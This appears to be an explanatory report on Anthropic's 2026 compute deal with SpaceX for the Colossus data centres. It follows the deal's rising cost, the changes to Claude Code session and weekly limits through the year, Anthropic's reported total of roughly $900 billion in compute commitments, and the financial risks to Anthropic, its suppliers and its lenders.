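Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, built it for its own models. According to the share-sale filing that Willison (2026) quotes, by May 2026 SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at a newer site, Colossus II. It could therefore rent out Colossus 1. The building, chips and power were already in place, and Anthropic's software already ran on Nvidia GPUs, so the deal avoided almost all of the usual 12-to-18-month wait.

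Anthropic took all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which it said was more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Ji describes Anthropic's access as exclusive in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic also expressed interest in working with SpaceX on data centres in orbit, but gave no date.

Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed the price and a wider scope. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total. Three months at the full rate would cost $3.75 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in the first quarter of 2026.

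If the monthly fee paid only for the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, each would cost about $7.80 an hour, almost twice the $4.08 that companies were paying that spring for one of Nvidia's latest chips. Part of the fee presumably covers Colossus II, though Anthropic may also have paid extra for speed.

The cost of the agreement then rose, from up to $84.5 billion in Anthropic's confidential prospectus by September to $120.5 billion by late October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company as expecting to pay about $3.1 billion a month, roughly two and a half times the fee agreed in May, once SpaceX had delivered everything, probably in December 2026.

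### Objections to the SpaceX deal

SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok, and under the terms disclosed in May either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reworked systems and slower service. The deal has grown since then, so a move would probably cost more now. Anthropic might also struggle to find that much capacity within 90 days at any price.

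SpaceX has strong reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer. The full monthly fee comes to about $37 billion a year, and SpaceX said it had enough capacity for its own models too, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Under later versions of the agreement, neither side can leave until initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, Anthropic could lose the chips if Grok became popular enough for SpaceX to need them back.

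Another objection concerns pollution in Memphis. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI for running gas turbines at the site without air permits. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need permits. The following month, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. This happened before Anthropic arrived, but Anthropic's fees now help pay for the site.

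Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover any electricity price increases they cause. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the company was still working out how to apply this to capacity leased in existing data centres. The promise may therefore not cover Colossus 1, and it does not address air pollution. Anthropic will face similar complaints elsewhere if it relies on gas. In late September it agreed to $3.4 billion of commitments for gas-fired generators, according to a Financial Times report cited in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

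### What changed on 6 May

Anthropic made three changes, all effective immediately:

- It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans.
- It removed the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code for Pro and Max accounts.
- It raised API rate limits for Opus models. On tier 1, the entry tier, the limit rose from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens a minute, ITPro reports.

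Pro and Max subscribers who worked at peak hours gained the most from the first two changes. If Anthropic had been deducting 1.5 tokens for each one they used at peak (the hypothetical figure from earlier), they could now use three times as many tokens in a peak-hour session. The announcement did not mention free users or ordinary chats, although the March reduction had applied to both.

The new API limit per minute was almost 17 times the old one and more than four times the largest request in the 50-step bug fix, which was 108,000 tokens. Anthropic did not need 17 times as many chips, because few developers send the maximum at the same time.

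The higher limits also started before all the new chips were available. Anthropic expected access to Colossus 1 "within the month", and it credited the higher limits to its other recent deals as well as the one with SpaceX. It may already have had some spare capacity, or been willing to run with very little to spare for a few weeks. Outages remained frequent until August, so the extra usage may have made the service less reliable.

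### Why twice the session is not twice the week

Anthropic left the weekly limit unchanged on 6 May, so doubling the allowance for each session lets subscribers use more in a week only until they reach that limit.

The table assumes that the weekly limit was originally worth eight full sessions, which is again an invented figure. It shows how much three subscribers could use each week, measured in sessions of the old size, if they had enough work to fill the larger sessions. It includes the two later changes to the weekly limit.

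| Sessions filled each week | Before 6 May | From 6 May | From 13 May | From 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The change of 6 May doubles the weekly usage of the lightest of these users. The other two get nothing extra over the week, but they have more freedom to choose when they work. Someone who fills two sessions a day from Monday would previously have reached the weekly limit on Thursday evening. With sessions twice the size, they would reach it on Tuesday evening and have to wait for the next week or pay for extra usage.

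A week later Anthropic eased this problem by raising the weekly limits too.

### Weekly limits from May to December

On 13 May Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% for the same plans that had received larger sessions. The increase did not apply to Claude's chat programs or Cowork. It was temporary, but Anthropic repeatedly extended it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code users keep 50% higher limits until July 19* (2026) reports one extension, and Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) reports another, to 19 August. The higher limits lasted until 14 September.

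Anthropic then made half of the increase permanent. A standard weekly limit of 100, for example, had risen to 150 in May and now fell to 125. That was 25% more than the old standard but 17% less than subscribers had been getting for four months.

Anthropic gave both percentages when it announced the change on 29 August, in two posts published in the same minute. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) reports that the post about the increase drew 5.4 million views and a correction from X users. Saini's (2026) headline, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, gives only the increase. paddo counts four end dates for the promotion and argues that subscribers were wrong to treat 150 as the baseline, although a four-month promotion is in effect the product.

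This announcement was still much clearer than the one in March. Subscribers had 16 days' notice and knew exactly how much their limits would change. A temporary increase also suited Anthropic, which couldn't predict demand and could end the extra usage without breaking a promise. But the repeated extensions made planning harder for subscribers. A team deciding in July whether to buy larger plans for the autumn did not know which limit would apply.

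How much work fits into an allowance also depends on the model. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, costs 1.6 times as much per input token as Opus 4.7 through the API. If Anthropic deducts usage from a plan in the same proportion, someone who switched all their work from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2 could process only 78% as much text as under the old weekly limit, though they might need fewer attempts.

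Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware. If plan limits reflected the full saving, the same allowance would cover two-thirds more tasks, far more than the 25% increase in September. But Anthropic hasn't published a formula for counting usage, so subscribers can't check whether they receive that saving.

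In the most recent change, at the end of October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, now called Ultra, but left their weekly allowance unchanged, EconoTimes reports. The first rollout included most current subscribers, while newer accounts could still have the five-hour limit. Verification presumably hinders account sharing and resale, which Anthropic had complained about when it introduced weekly limits.

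### Whether rationing ended

The emergency measures of the spring had mostly gone by December. The larger sessions and higher API limits appear to be still in force, and Claude Code no longer uses up Pro and Max sessions faster in the American morning. On Ultra, the most expensive plan, Anthropic has even removed the limit that spread heavy use over the day. That would have been reckless if compute were still as scarce at the busiest hours as it was in March, although Ultra subscribers are probably a small share of users.

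The remaining weekly limits are weak evidence of a shortage, because a flat-fee plan needs some limit even when chips are plentiful. The September cut is better evidence. With idle chips available, Anthropic could have left the weekly limits at 150 at little cost and avoided the complaints. Instead it lowered them while buying short-term compute at high prices. It may also have wanted better margins, or more customers for its larger plans, but those motives are hard to separate from the cost of compute.

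Spending also suggests a partial recovery. Compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to Observer. Anthropic was now dealing with the shortage more by paying for expensive chips and less by turning users away.

Anthropic still did not have as much capacity as it wanted. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said in September that finding computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported in October that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw Anthropic as a competitor and that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from them. Anthropic's S-1 likewise describes demand as greater than supply. These statements cover capacity for research as well as for customers, so they don't mean that subscribers were still as restricted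 as in the spring. Brown, and Anthropic in its S-1, were also making a case for more investment in computing.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments in autumn 2026 range from about $450 billion to more than $900 billion, mainly because they cover different contracts and periods. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the company's own total from 10 November. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* republishes a Reuters report on the confidential prospectus in September, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* repeats Fortune's count.

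| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $451.6 billion | EconoTimes | The part of the November total that falls before the end of 2030 |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Computing from six suppliers, without chip leases |
| $518 billion | CNA | Six partners in September, including Broadcom's chip leases |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | $417 billion under contract, plus TPUs for 2028 to 2031 |
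| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All the large deals named in the S-1, plus the same TPUs |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchases and leases through 2045, without those TPUs |

About half of the difference between $518 billion and $807 billion comes from the TPUs that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, which could cost $125 billion to $150 billion. The deals with Nscale and Lambda add $86 billion, and the SpaceX agreement had grown by $36 billion since the September prospectus. Larger commitments to Microsoft and Google make up the rest.

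Anthropic's own total is even higher because it includes commitments beyond the large deals named in the S-1, some of them running until 2045. The company put the total at $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. Adding the TPUs for 2028 to 2031 would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion may not be spent, because it depends on conditions such as financing and permits, or on contracts that can be ended early, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining $680 billion or so is much harder to avoid and includes minimum payments of at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic makes these minimum payments only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

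### The risk of buying too much

The first payments look manageable, at $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 against annualized revenue of $81 billion in October 2026. The bill then rises to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If compute continued to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its pace in the third quarter. Anthropic had just grown 12-fold in a year and could easily reach that figure, but it would be much harder if growth kept slowing as it did over the summer.

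If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and Anthropic's other costs stayed at about a third of revenue, as they were in the third quarter excluding the charge for matching donations, it would fall short by about $63 billion a year once the larger bills arrived. The $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit lines it had at the end of September would last a little over two years. It has since raised more through its IPO, which would give it longer to adjust.

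In that situation, Anthropic could use the exit clause in its SpaceX agreement to save up to $37 billion a year, more than half of the shortfall. The same clause allows SpaceX, a competitor, to withdraw the chips. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer a more secure supply but are almost impossible to exit.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand turned out to be low. The company has not published that scenario, so outsiders can't tell whether the new commitments meet the same standard. His warning to Patel about bankruptcy suggests he takes the risk seriously, but Anthropic's commitments have grown greatly since then.

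Falling prices add to the risk because Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are set in dollars, while the price its customers pay per token can fall. After a 20% price cut, it has to sell 25% more tokens to earn the same revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April.

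Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what Vercel's customers spent, so many of them were willing to pay more for Claude. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. That would support the industry, but Anthropic would also have to keep its share.

If Anthropic did buy too much, its suppliers and lenders could also lose money. In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic from 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* explains that if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference between the sale price and that 72.5%. If $60 billion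 were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

Such a low price is possible because fewer companies can use Google's specialized TPUs than Nvidia's chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA therefore considers TPUs riskier to lease to someone else. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that guarantees like Broadcom's may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The International Monetary Fund has a similar worry about companies such as Google and Amazon, which are Anthropic's shareholders as well as its suppliers. If AI earned less than they expected, their shares could fall just as Anthropic failed to make its promised payments.

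Some analysts expect a milder version of the problem. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners thinks Anthropic will return to profit within a quarter or two and then start losing money again. thezvi, who put the commitments at about $800 billion, expects the company to need even more compute than it has ordered.
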